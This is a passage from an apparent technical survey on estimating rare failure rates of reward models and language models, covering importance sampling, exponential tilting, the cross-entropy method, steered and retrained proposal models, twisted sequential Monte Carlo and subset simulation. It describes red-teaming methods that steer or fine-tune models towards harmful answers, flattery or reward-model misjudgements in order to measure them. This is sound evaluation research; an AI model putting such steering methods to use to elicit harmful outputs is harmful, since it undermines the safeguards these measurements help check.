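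The estimate is right on average if Q can produce every failure that P can. The expected value of a single draw is the sum of Q(z) w(z) F(z) over the inputs that Q can produce, and Q(z) cancels in each term to leave P(z) F(z). This sum is p minus the probability, under P, of any failures that Q can't produce, and drawing more samples does not correct that shortfall. Q can leave out correctly judged inputs, since they add nothing to the sum.

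Computing a weight requires a sample's probability under both the original distribution and the proposal. These probabilities can be calculated for responses but not for prompts from a company's logs. However, the prompt's unknown probability cancels if the investigator draws prompts from the logs as usual and uses the proposal only for responses. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the same cancellation to test controllers in simulators that can be run but whose probabilities cannot be calculated.

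A proposal that changes only the responses helps less when failures depend on rare prompts. In the earlier example, only one prompt in 10,000 asked for the kind of proof that the reward model misjudged. Such a proposal can make every one of those proofs wrong, but it still produces a failure only once in 10,000 draws. Measuring the rate to within 10% then takes about a million judged samples instead of 100 million. To do better, the investigator could sort the logs by topic, sample proof requests more often by a known factor, and include that factor in the weight.

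### The perfect proposal

The variance of the estimate is the mean square of one draw minus the squared mean, divided by n:

variance = (1/n) × (Σ P(z)² F(z)/Q(z) − p²).

The variance is zero when the proposal is the reference distribution conditioned on failure, Q*(z) = P(z) F(z)/p, which produces only failures and keeps their relative probabilities. Every weight is then P(z)/Q*(z) = p, so, as Beck and Zuev point out, a single sample gives the exact answer. But computing that weight requires already knowing p, the quantity being estimated.

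Samples from Q* alone would not be enough to estimate the failure rate either. A company with a perfectly representative collection of its reward model's failures could see which kinds were most common, but not whether failures happen once in a thousand inputs or once in a billion.

The same obstacle appears when a language model generates from Q* one token at a time. The model would have to multiply each possible next token's usual probability by the chance that the finished text will be a failure if that token is added, then divide by the chance of failure before it is added. Before the first token, that chance is p. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that calculating these chances exactly means summing over all possible continuations. With GPT-2 Small's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

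### Scarcity and dispersion

A practical proposal falls short of Q* in two ways: it does not always fail, and it distorts the relative probabilities of the failures. Yang and colleagues separate the two effects. Let r be the probability that a draw from the proposal is a failure (r(x, y), with its arguments, is still the reward model's score). Let P_E and Q_E be the reference and the proposal, each conditioned on failure. The chi-square divergence between them is

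χ² = Σ (P_E(z) − Q_E(z))² / Q_E(z) = Σ P_E(z)²/Q_E(z) − 1,

which is zero if they are identical. For every failure, P(z) = p P_E(z) and Q(z) = r Q_E(z). Substituting these into the variance gives (p²/n) × ((1 + χ²)/r − 1), or

variance = (p²/n) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

The term (1 − r)/r measures event scarcity, the variance due to draws that are not failures. If the proposal is the reference distribution, then r = p and χ² = 0, and the formula reduces to the one for plain counting. The term χ²/r measures weight dispersion, the variance due to raising the probability of some failures much more than others. It grows when the proposal rarely produces a failure that is relatively likely under the reference distribution, because that failure then has a very large weight when it does appear. Yang and colleagues use "coverage" for how well a proposal preserves the relative probabilities of the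 failures.

Suppose a policy can give ten wrong answers that a reward model overrates, with a total probability of one in a million. One answer accounts for 40% of that probability, three for 15% each and six for 2.5% each. The table compares plain counting with three proposals. The matched proposal gives one of these ten answers on 20% of draws and keeps their relative proportions. The uneven proposal gives one on 90% of draws but hardly ever gives the policy's most common one. The timid proposal keeps the proportions but gives one of the ten on only one in 1,000 draws.

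| | Plain counting | Matched | Uneven | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the commonest answer | 0.4 in a million | 8% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Probability of each middling answer (three) | 0.15 in a million | 3% | 20% | 0.015% |
| Probability of each rare answer (six) | 0.025 in a million | 0.5% | 5% | 0.0025% |
| Total failure rate r | 1 in a million | 20% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Event scarcity | 999,999 | 4 | 0.1 | 999 |
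| Weight dispersion | 0 | 0 | 1,599 | 0 |
| Relative error with 1,000 samples | 3,160% | 6.3% | 126% | 100% |
| Samples for a 10% relative error | 100 million | 400 | 160,000 | 99,900 |

The uneven proposal produces failures 900 times as often as the timid one but still needs more samples. Almost all of its variance comes from the most common failing answer, which it draws only once in 10,000 samples and which has a weight over 5,000 times that of any other failure. About 90% of runs of 1,000 samples never draw this answer and give an estimate near 0.6 in a million. A run that draws it once gives about 4.6 in a million. The estimates average to the correct value over many runs, but hardly any single run comes close to it.

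All three proposals need fewer samples than plain counting here, but a worse proposal could need more. If the uneven proposal gave the most common answer a probability below 0.16 in a million (40% of its reference probability), importance sampling would need more samples than counting, even with a 90% failure rate. Art Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that the method can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

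### Effective sample size

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² with sums over the sample, is a common measure of how uneven the weights are. It always lies between 1, when a single weight dominates, and n, when all weights are equal (*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, 2020). In large samples it is about n/(1 + χ²), where χ² here is the divergence of the whole reference distribution from the whole proposal.

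For a rare failure, this overall figure can mislead. A proposal that fails on 99.9% of draws and matches the failures perfectly gives a relative error of about 3% from one sample. It barely resembles the reference distribution, though, and its effective sample size is at most about 0.1% of n. The more useful figure is the effective sample size among the failures alone. As a share of the number of failures drawn, it approaches e = 1/(1 + χ²), with the chi-square divergence computed within the event as before. The relative error of the estimate is then

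√((1/(re) − 1)/n),

which is the formula for plain counting with re in place of p. Importance sampling is therefore exactly as precise as counting an event of probability re. For the matched proposal this is one in 5, for the timid one it is one in 1,000, and for the uneven one it is one in 1,600.

An investigator has to estimate e from the weights in the sample, which contain no information about failures that were never drawn. When 1,000 draws from the uneven proposal miss the most common answer, the effective sample size among the failures is estimated at 97%, while the true value is 0.07%.

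Variance can also make a proposal look worse than it is. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed to get close to p in most runs is roughly exp(KL(P_E‖Q)), provided the logarithm of the weight stays fairly close to its mean. This number is never larger than (1 + χ²)/r and can be far smaller. In one of their examples, each sample is 100 flips of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL rule gives about 3,700 samples, accurate to within a factor of perhaps 50, while the variance formula requires 2.8 million even for a relative error of 100%.

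The proviso matters for reward models, whose failures may form a few unrelated clusters. In the ten-answer example, the KL rule gives a sample size of only 22 for the uneven proposal, because the weights are far too spread out for the theorem to be informative, and the variance is the better warning in that case.

### Exponential tilting

Beck and Zuev mention two simple ways to construct a proposal: shifting the mean of a distribution towards the failures, or widening the distribution so that it reaches them. Exponential tilting generalises the shift. It takes some quantity h(z) that tends to be large for failures and sets

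Q(z) = P(z) exp(θh(z)) / M(θ), where M(θ) = Σ P(z) exp(θh(z)).

The number θ controls the strength of the tilt, and M(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight is M(θ) exp(−θh(z)), so inputs with the same h have the same weight.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate tilting with the probability of at least 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, which is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. (They print 0.7 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is impossible because any single sequence of 100 flips already has probability 8 × 10⁻³¹. Their estimate of 10²⁸ samples for the tilted coin is also far too high.) If h is the number of heads, tilting replaces the fair coin with a biased one. Its bias makes a large difference:

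| Coin used for sampling | How often it gives at least 90 heads | Samples for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 80% heads | 0.6% | 24,000 |
| 90% heads | 58% | 510 |
| 99% heads | almost always | 1.1 billion |

Too strong a tilt is much worse here than too weak a one. Under the fair coin, 89% of the sequences with at least 90 heads have exactly 90. The coin with 99% heads gives exactly 90 only seven times in 100 million, so it nearly always produces more heads than the sequences that matter. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for long sequences the best choice puts the average at the threshold, which agrees with David Siegmund's 1976 result from minimising the variance.

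### The cross-entropy method

For a coin, a formula gives the right tilt. In most engineering problems no such formula exists, and the *Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* treats the choice of tilting parameters as the major drawback of importance sampling. The cross-entropy method finds them by trial. It needs a family of proposals with adjustable parameters, and a level function, a number computed on any input that says how close it is to failure. Corso and colleagues describe these steps:

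1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, starting with the reference distribution, and compute the weight and the level of each.
2. Sort the batch by level and keep the best fraction, for example the top tenth. The lowest level among them becomes a temporary threshold, which may not go beyond the real one.
3. Refit the proposal by choosing the parameters that maximise the sum of w(z) log Q(z) over the inputs kept.
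4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real one, then estimate p from the weighted samples.

The refit makes the proposal resemble the reference distribution conditioned on passing the temporary threshold, by minimising the KL divergence from that conditioned distribution to the proposal. In the last round the target is Q*, which *A Study on the Cross-Entropy Method for Rare-Event Probability Estimation* calls the "ideal (but unattainable) zero-variance distribution". The weights are essential because without them each refit would copy the current proposal's bias towards certain samples.

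With the coin, the level is the number of heads, and refitting sets the new bias to the weighted average share of heads in the sequences kept. If the batches are large, the temporary threshold climbs through about 56, 64, 71, 77, 83 and 88 heads and reaches 90 in the seventh round. The final coin lands heads 90.1% of the time. A few thousand sequences are enough to find a proposal for an event too rare to observe by flipping a fair coin.

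The weighted method has worked much less well on text. Yang and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 Small, to make the model produce a particular rare token within ten tokens of "Once upon a time". After 300 rounds of 128 texts, the three target tokens, with probabilities between two in a million and six in 10,000, were only 1.4 to 8.8 times as common as before. Two of these three factors are very rough because they rest on a single occurrence in 64,000 samples. A useful proposal for such events would need to raise their frequency by hundreds or many thousands of times. An unweighted version that trained on the highest-scoring texts concentrated too heavily on the few texts it had already found. Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, trains the language model's weights directly.

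A single proposal may also be unable to reach several separate clusters of failures, so Corso and colleagues train several proposals and combine them. Each sample's weight is its reference probability divided by its average probability under all the proposals, whichever one produced it. In the ten-answer example, half the samples could come from the uneven proposal and half from the timid one. Reaching a 10% error would then take 130,000 samples if each kept the weight from its own proposal, but 64,000 with the averaged weights, which is fewer than either proposal needs alone.

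The mixture can include the reference distribution, an approach statisticians call defensive importance sampling. If the reference distribution supplies a tenth of the samples, no weight can exceed 10, and the variance is never higher than that of plain counting with a tenth as many samples. Including it would hardly help the uneven proposal, though, because the reference distribution almost never produces the most common answer either.

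### Tilting towards a reward model's errors

The obvious way to tilt the proposal for a reward model is towards higher scores. Each response gets a probability proportional to π(y | x) exp(score/T), where a lower temperature T means a stronger tilt. This distribution is the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength T, and reinforcement learning from human feedback already approximates that policy.

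Such a proposal produces high-scoring responses, but most of those scores may be correct. When counting overrated bad answers, the judge can already skip every response below the threshold, which left a million verdicts in the earlier example. A proposal that produced only responses above the threshold, in the right proportions, would need just as many verdicts. The tilt is still worthwhile because it avoids generating and scoring the other responses, but it does not reduce the amount of judging.

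For margin errors, the tilt should favour large gaps between the score and the true quality. To see how much this matters, let quality and error be independent standard normal variables, and let the score be their sum. A failure is a score that exceeds the quality by more than 5, which happens about three times in 10 million.

| Proposal | Samples for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Plain counting | 350 million |
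| Tilt towards the score, θ = 1.7 (the best value) | 4.1 million |
| Tilt towards the score, θ = 5 | 48 trillion |
| Tilt towards the gap, θ = 5 | 570 |

Tilting towards the score raises quality as much as it raises error. Correcting for the change in quality through the weights adds a great deal of variance, even though that change is unrelated to the failure. At θ = 5, half the draws are failures under either tilt, but tilting towards the score is over 100,000 times worse than counting.

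However, calculating the gap for a response requires a verdict from the reference judge, and calculating M(θ) exactly would require one for every possible response. An investigator would need an easily computed stand-in for the judge, such as a second reward model, and could tilt the proposal using the difference between the original reward model's score and the stand-in's. The weights would remain exact as long as the investigator could compute the proposal's probabilities, and the reference judge would still decide which samples were failures.

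Yang and colleagues' analysis of such stand-ins, which they call surrogates, suggests that overlooking some of the failures is worse than also favouring harmless inputs. Favouring harmless inputs wastes samples, whereas failures that the surrogate overlooks get very large weights. In a preliminary experiment, they used a proposal trained to produce one token to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error was lowest for the event the proposal had been trained on, and grew both when other tokens also counted as the event and when the event required additional tokens.

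With a second reward model, the main danger is a mistake that both models make, which is likely if they learned from the same preference data. The two models' scores for such a response are nearly equal, so the response's importance weight is about M(θ). If the score difference averages zero under the reference distribution, M(θ) is greater than 1, and the proposal samples the shared mistake less often than the reference distribution does.

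## Building proposal distributions for text

Researchers have built proposal distributions for language models mainly by changing the inputs a model receives or by changing how it writes its responses. Their experiments measure how often a model produces a certain word, gives a harmful answer or gets a maths problem wrong. These designs are harder to apply to a reward model, because it is less obvious what should steer the search towards its misjudgements.

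### Changing the inputs

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on the eight distributions of random strings mentioned earlier, estimating how often a small language model ranks a particular token first. The models were transformers (the standard neural network for language) with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. For nearly every pairing of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with known probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times (2¹⁶) per target, which is too few for plain counting to give a useful answer.

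Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately. The model gives every candidate next token a raw score called a logit, and the token with the highest logit ranks first. For each position i and each token v that could stand there, ITGIS uses the gradient of the target's logit to approximate how much that logit would rise if v stood in position i. The average of this figure over a batch of inputs is s_i(v). The new probability of v in that position is proportional to

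p_i(v) exp(s_i(v)/T),

where p_i(v) is its original probability and T is again the temperature. Tilting the distribution changes the average gradients, which in turn change the tilt, so the method updates the two alternately over 256 batches of 256 inputs. Every batch gives an unbiased estimate, and the final answer is their average.

The proposal in Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) tilts whole inputs, giving each input x a probability proportional to P(x) exp(target logit/T). If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, this proposal can favour matching pairs, whereas ITGIS can only favour particular tokens in each position. MHIS cannot sample from the proposal directly, so it uses a random walk. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to choose a promising replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs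 in proportion to their proposal probabilities in the long run. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048. The weights include the proposal's normalising constant, which MHIS estimates from the same samples, so its result is not exactly unbiased.

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. A perfect estimate has a loss of zero, and one that is almost four times too low or eleven times too high has a loss of about 1.5.

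| Model | Best constant guess | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Two other methods, which extrapolate from the model's activations without searching for inputs, did better than the constant guess but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton think MHIS does better on larger models because interactions between tokens matter more in them. That would favour MHIS for reward models, which are far larger, but results from three small transformers are weak evidence. Whether MHIS beat ITGIS also depended on the input distribution. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that follow the pattern of a spelling alphabet, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS, but on Spanish tokens ITGIS had the lower loss, at 1.66 compared with 2.19.

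An investigator who doesn't know any true probabilities should expect larger errors than these, because Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates before computing the losses, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. Nobody has such probabilities for a reward model's rare failures. Wu and Hilton's way of choosing the temperature would be easier to copy. They tried nine values on 100 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, then used the best value on the rarer targets. For a reward model, an investigator could tune the proposal on misjudgements common enough to count.

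Both methods assume that the tokens in an input are independent, which is not true of a policy's responses. ITGIS requires this assumption, but MHIS could work without it, and Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define the input distribution. However, replacing one word in the middle of a fluent answer usually makes the words after it much less likely, so MHIS would reject most changes.

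Inputs can also vary in more natural ways. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues turned school maths problems into templates with variable parameters. A small subset of the inputs caused most of the failures in the models they tested, which included gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Sampling failure-prone inputs more often required up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. They also found that models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks can have substantially different failure rates.

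Oversampling a single region can cut the number of samples needed 156-fold only if that region contains over 99% of the failures and under 1% of the inputs. Suppose instead that 1% of the inputs account for 90% of the failures. If an investigator can only choose how heavily to sample that 1%, the best choice is to take 23% of the samples from it, which cuts the number needed to a sixth. The other 10% of the failures limit the gain, because this plan samples them slightly less often than uniform sampling does.

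The same approach would suit a reward model with a known weakness. For example, a template for flawed proofs, with variable numbers, wording and length, would define a large family of responses with known probabilities. But the resulting error rate would apply to that family, not to the answers a policy writes.

### Steered models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the prompt fixed and studied how the model's answers varied. They asked five safety-trained models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but for 74% of them, at least one of its 10,000 randomly sampled answers was harmful.

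Angell and colleagues build their proposal with activation steering, which shifts a model's answers towards some trait by adjusting its internal activations as it writes. They sample from a copy of the model steered towards harmful answers, then correct for the steering with importance weights. Three settings control how far the proposal departs from the original model: the strength of the steering, a mixing parameter that blends the two models' next-token probabilities, and the point in the answer at which the original model takes over. They choose one combination for each model by applying the cross-entropy objective to a tenth of the questions.

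Blending at every token protects less against large weights than the defensive mixture described earlier, in which some whole samples come from the reference distribution. If the original model supplies 90% of each next-token distribution, no token can have a weight above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Over 100 tokens, however, the limit grows to (1/0.9)^100, or about 38,000. If the original model instead wrote 90% of the complete answers, no answer could have a weight above about 1.11.

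Switching from the proposal to the original policy partway through an answer controls the weights more effectively, because the two models' probabilities are identical after the switch and only the opening affects the weight. This works well if the opening largely decides how the answer will turn out. In the earlier example of the flawed proof, an answer that begins by multiplying the primes together, then multiplying by 4 and adding 1, has already gone wrong. A proposal could make that opening common and let the policy write the rest.

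For most questions, estimates from 1,000 samples per question agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting, and estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They got similar results for flattery and made-up facts, with larger gains where these behaviors were rarer.

The ordinary samples can't confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000, and the comparison leaves out every question that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. For one question, the method put the probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 at five in a trillion. That estimate may be correct, or the steered model may have missed the ways Phi-4 usually gives a harmful answer to that question.

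### Retraining the model as a proposal

Yang and colleagues search for a proposal by changing the language model's weights. The weights determine every next-token probability, so a small change to them produces a complete new distribution over texts. Iterative Unalignment trains such a change in 300 steps, each of which has four parts:

1. Draw 128 texts from the current proposal.
2. Compute a surrogate for the event. For the appearance of a rare token, this is the token's average log probability over all positions, whether or not it appears.
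3. Compute a penalty, the KL divergence of the proposal's next-token probabilities from the original model's, summed over the positions in each text.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the surrogate minus λ times the penalty.

The method also adjusts λ during training. While fewer than 10% of the texts contain the event, it tracks the effective sample size of the whole batch. Once that share reaches 10%, it tracks the effective sample size among only the texts with the event. If the tracked value falls below its target, the method raises λ, which keeps the proposal closer to the original model. After training, it draws new texts from the final proposal and weights them exactly.

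To test the method, Yang and colleagues needed true probabilities for events that occur about once in 100 million texts. They generated about a million ordinary texts and, in each one, added up the model's probability for the target token at every position until the token first appeared. The average of these sums estimates the probability that the token appears in a text, and every text contributes to it, even those that don't contain the token. For an event with a probability of four in a billion, the relative error was only 0.74%.

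They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The table shows how many texts each method needs to come within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of runs on GPT-2 Small. The last column compares total computing time, including training the proposal.

| Event | Probability | Plain counting | Iterative Unalignment | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017-fold |
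| "a", "the", "king" in order | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| One rare token within 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |

With ten-token texts, training one proposal takes as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary texts. Plain counting needs about 3/p texts to estimate an event's probability p within a factor of ten, because one occurrence is enough for that accuracy and, by the rule of three, 3/p texts contain at least one occurrence 95% of the time. Training a proposal therefore saves time only for events rarer than about one in 15,000.

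The results were weaker on harder problems. When the three words could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover every ordering. For single tokens of similar rarity, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small, though still far fewer than plain counting would need. These events also have an unusually good surrogate, because the model itself computes the target token's probability at every position. Yang and colleagues chose them partly for this reason, so that they could study training a proposal separately from finding a surrogate. For a reward model, finding the surrogate would be the main difficulty.

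A good surrogate also needs a good sampler. Yang and colleagues used the same surrogate in a random-walk sampler developed by Jake Dorman and colleagues, which cuts a text at a random point and rewrites the rest. With 128,000 texts per event, this sampler measured two less rare events fairly well but never produced any of the three with probabilities below one in 100,000. Iterative Unalignment produced those three in 26% to 35% of its samples with less computation.

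### Selecting among partial responses

A method can also decide which responses to continue while the model is writing them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write K texts in parallel. A twist function ψ predicts from each partial text how likely it is to end in the event. After every new token, the text gets the weight

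[P(token)/Q(token)] × [ψ(text with the token)/ψ(text without it)],

where P and Q are the original model's and the proposal's probabilities for that token. The method then draws K texts, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This copies promising texts and drops unpromising ones. At the last token, the actual outcome F replaces the prediction. Averaging the weights at each step and multiplying the averages together gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, even if the predictions are poor.

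Zhao and colleagues applied this to a small model that writes children's stories. The rare event was a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, which could take hundreds of thousands of ordinary samples to find. Importance sampling with the original model as the proposal generally found none. When the learned twist functions also influenced the choice of each token, the estimates became accurate with far fewer samples. Copying and dropping texts made no further difference, so the gain in this case came from the learned proposal.

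Yang and colleagues tested a simpler version, which looks two tokens ahead instead of using a learned prediction, on ten rare-token events. On average, it was 0.87 times as efficient as plain counting. The repeated selection left copies of only a few openings, so most ways of reaching the event disappeared. This result isn't evidence against learned twist functions, but training them to predict a rare event requires examples of it. Zhao and colleagues get approximate examples from the sampler itself, which helps only once the sampler comes close to the event.

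Predictions from partial texts can also improve an estimate after sampling. In *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) break the outcome of a text into contributions from each token, then replace each contribution with its average over all the tokens the model could have chosen. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities. Yang and colleagues' way of finding true probabilities for rare tokens is a special case. When Re and colleagues had to learn the prediction, the benefit was much smaller: it reduced the variance of an importance-sampling estimator for rare events by a median of 12%. In their experiment, that was equivalent to sampling about 900,000 more texts. A misjudgement usually depends on the whole response, so the gain is likely to be closer to 12% than to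 the much larger gain for single tokens.

### Applying these designs to a reward model

For a reward model, the proposal can be a steered or retrained copy of the policy, or the same policy with an added instruction, such as a request for a convincing but flawed proof. In each case, running the policy and the proposal on the finished response gives the two probabilities in its importance weight. The designs differ in the access they require and in what steers the search:

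| Design | Access to the policy | What steers the search |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | None, but tokens must be independent | Gradients of the reward model's score |
| MHIS | Probabilities of whole responses | Gradients of the reward model's score |
| Steered copy | Internal activations | Examples of misjudged responses |
| Iterative Unalignment | Trainable weights | A surrogate with a signal at every token |
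| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Next-token probabilities | A prediction of the outcome from a partial response |

Iterative Unalignment would need some adaptation, since most reward models score only finished text. Yang and colleagues faced a similar problem with a profanity classifier that adds up a weight for each word. They solved it by replacing each word's weight with the average weight of the words the model might have written. This worked because the classifier's score is a sum of word weights, which isn't how a reward model scores text.

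Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only the scores of finished responses. Its usual objective, a reward minus a KL penalty, has the same form as the one in Iterative Unalignment. But the resulting proposal may concentrate on a few kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues compared proposals from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with several alternatives. They measured the KL divergence of the target distribution from each proposal, the quantity in Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample-size rule.

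For toxic stories, PPO had a divergence of 1.32 nats, against 1.07 for Zhao and colleagues' method. The gap was much wider when the model had to write text that led into a given continuation, where PPO averaged 14.1 nats and the best method 4.9. By the sample-size rule, those averages correspond to roughly 1.3 million and 130 samples. However, the best method had correct examples to learn from in that task, which a search for rare misjudgements would not have at the start.

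### What should steer the search

A surrogate's recall is the share of the event that it rates highly, and its precision is the share of highly rated texts that belong to the event. Yang and colleagues put recall first, for the reason given earlier. For example, suppose misjudgements have a total probability of one in a million and an investigator wants a relative error of 10%. If a surrogate flags every misjudgement but only one in 1,000 flagged responses is real, a proposal that generates flagged responses in the right proportions needs about 100,000 verdicts from the reference judge. If another surrogate flags only misjudgements but misses a fifth of them, the investigator has to find the missing fifth by sampling from the policy itself, and even the best mixture of the proposal and the policy needs about 20 million verdicts.

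If the surrogate misses 20% of the misjudgements, the estimate will be 20% too low, which an investigator who only wants the order of magnitude could ignore. But the samples would look the same if the surrogate had missed 99% of them.

The reward model's own score is the simplest surrogate. Every overrated bad answer has a high score by definition, so the score has perfect recall for that kind of failure. Its precision is low, and it falls as the reward model improves, because fewer of the high scores are mistakes. In the earlier example, only one high score in 10,000 was wrong, which is why the measurement still took a million verdicts. The score is a poor guide to margin errors, as the comparison of tilts showed.

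Disagreement between reward models should be more precise. If a second reward model gives a low score to an answer that the first one rates highly, at least one of them is wrong. The weakness is recall, because this method misses the shared mistakes discussed earlier. Adding more reward models helps if the investigator compares the first model's score with the lowest of the others, because a mistake is then missed only if every model overrates the answer. Comparing it with their average would miss an answer that most of the models overrate. If each additional model independently shared 30% of the first one's mistakes, three additional models would leave less than 3% of those mistakes unflagged. Reward models with similar training data will have more mistakes in common than this example assumes.

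An investigator can measure part of this overlap in advance by taking benchmark items that the first reward model gets wrong and counting how many the others also get wrong. This gives the recall for common mistakes, which may differ from the recall for rare ones.

Known failures offer another starting point. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of searching for bad inputs can become an importance-sampling method if one can compute the weights. The search must then produce a distribution, not just a list of examples. The token-swapping search by Kwa and colleagues found high-scoring texts, but the policy would practically never have written them. Such texts add almost nothing to the failure rate, so the search must also favour responses that the policy is more likely to write.

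One solution is to build a separate proposal for each known weakness. One version of the policy might write flawed proofs in the style of a textbook, while another might write long answers that never address the question. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives to steering, and both would work here. The investigator could combine the samples using the averaged weights described earlier. These proposals can only cover known weaknesses, so they complement a surrogate based on disagreement, which could reveal new ones.

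Even a proposal with poor recall can provide a lower bound on the failure rate p. An importance-sampling estimate with exact weights is never negative, and its average is at most p. The probability that it exceeds 20p is therefore at most 5%, since otherwise its average would be above p. If the estimate is two in a million, the investigator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at least one in ten million. The estimate doesn't provide an upper bound, because the proposal may have missed any number of failures.

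### Verdicts and prompts

Iterative Unalignment would also require many verdicts during training, because it adjusts λ according to which texts in each batch contain the event. Training on 300 batches of 128 texts takes 38,400 checks, compared with about 1,100 for the final estimate in the 50-token tests. Checking whether a token appears costs nothing, but at one cent per verdict from a reference judge, the training checks would cost $384. Plain counting would still cost far more, since estimating a failure rate of one in ten million to within a factor of ten takes about 30 million verdicts, or $300,000. This comparison assumes a surrogate as good as the one for single tokens.

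A larger obstacle is the number of prompts. Yang and colleagues train a new proposal for each event, always with the same prompt, whereas a reward model's failure rate is an average over many prompts and may depend on only a few of them. Angell and colleagues used another language model to reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one question, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst rewording. If all 26 versions were equally common, that rewording alone would raise the average to at least 1%.

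If reward models are similarly sensitive to how users phrase their prompts, a precise estimate for one prompt is of little use. For a fixed number of judged responses, drawing a new prompt for each response gives the most accurate estimate, but this requires a proposal that works for every prompt. The steered models come closest to providing one, since Angell and colleagues used a single proposal for each model across all their harmful questions.

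## Reaching a rare failure through intermediate levels

Importance sampling needs a proposal that reaches the failures directly. Engineers often reach them in stages instead, which requires no proposal, only a level function like the one in the cross-entropy method. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, illustrates this with a coin. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, so counting complete runs would take a very long time. But the probability is also a product of twenty factors of one half, each the chance of one more head after an unbroken run, and a few hundred flips are enough to estimate each factor.

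In general, let F₁, F₂, …, F_m be a series of events, each contained in the one before, with failure itself as the last. Then

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

Six factors of 10% make one in a million.

### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published the standard version, subset simulation, in 2001, to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes. With 1,000 samples per level and a target of 10%, it works as follows:

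1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the reference distribution and compute the level of each.
2. Sort them and place a threshold halfway between the 100th and 101st highest levels. The estimated probability of passing it is 10% by construction.
3. Start a Markov chain, a kind of random walk, from each of the 100 survivors. Each step proposes a change to the input, accepts or rejects it by a rule that keeps the walk true to the reference distribution, and also rejects anything below the threshold. Nine steps per chain bring the total back to 1,000.
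4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the new batch until at least 100 of its members pass the real threshold.
5. Multiply together a factor of 0.1 for each intermediate threshold and the share of the last batch that fails.

The survivors already follow the reference distribution conditioned on passing the threshold, so the chains need no warm-up period.

For a policy's responses, a natural step is to cut the text at a random point and have the policy rewrite the rest. The old and new endings both come from the policy, so their probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule. If all responses have the same length, the chain accepts every rewrite that stays above the threshold. Subset simulation on responses would therefore need neither the policy's probabilities nor importance weights. A step could also replace the prompt with another from a company's logs and generate a new response. The unknown probability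 of a prompt cancels too, but such a large change would rarely stay above a high threshold.

### The error formula

Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, give an approximate relative error for m levels of N samples each:

relative error = √( m × (1 − p₀)/(N p₀) × (1 + γ) ),

where p₀ is the conditional probability at each level, here 10%. With m = 1 and γ = 0, this is the formula for plain counting. The correlation factor γ accounts for the similarity of successive states in a chain:

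γ = 2 Σ (1 − i/10) ρ(i), with i running from 1 to 9,

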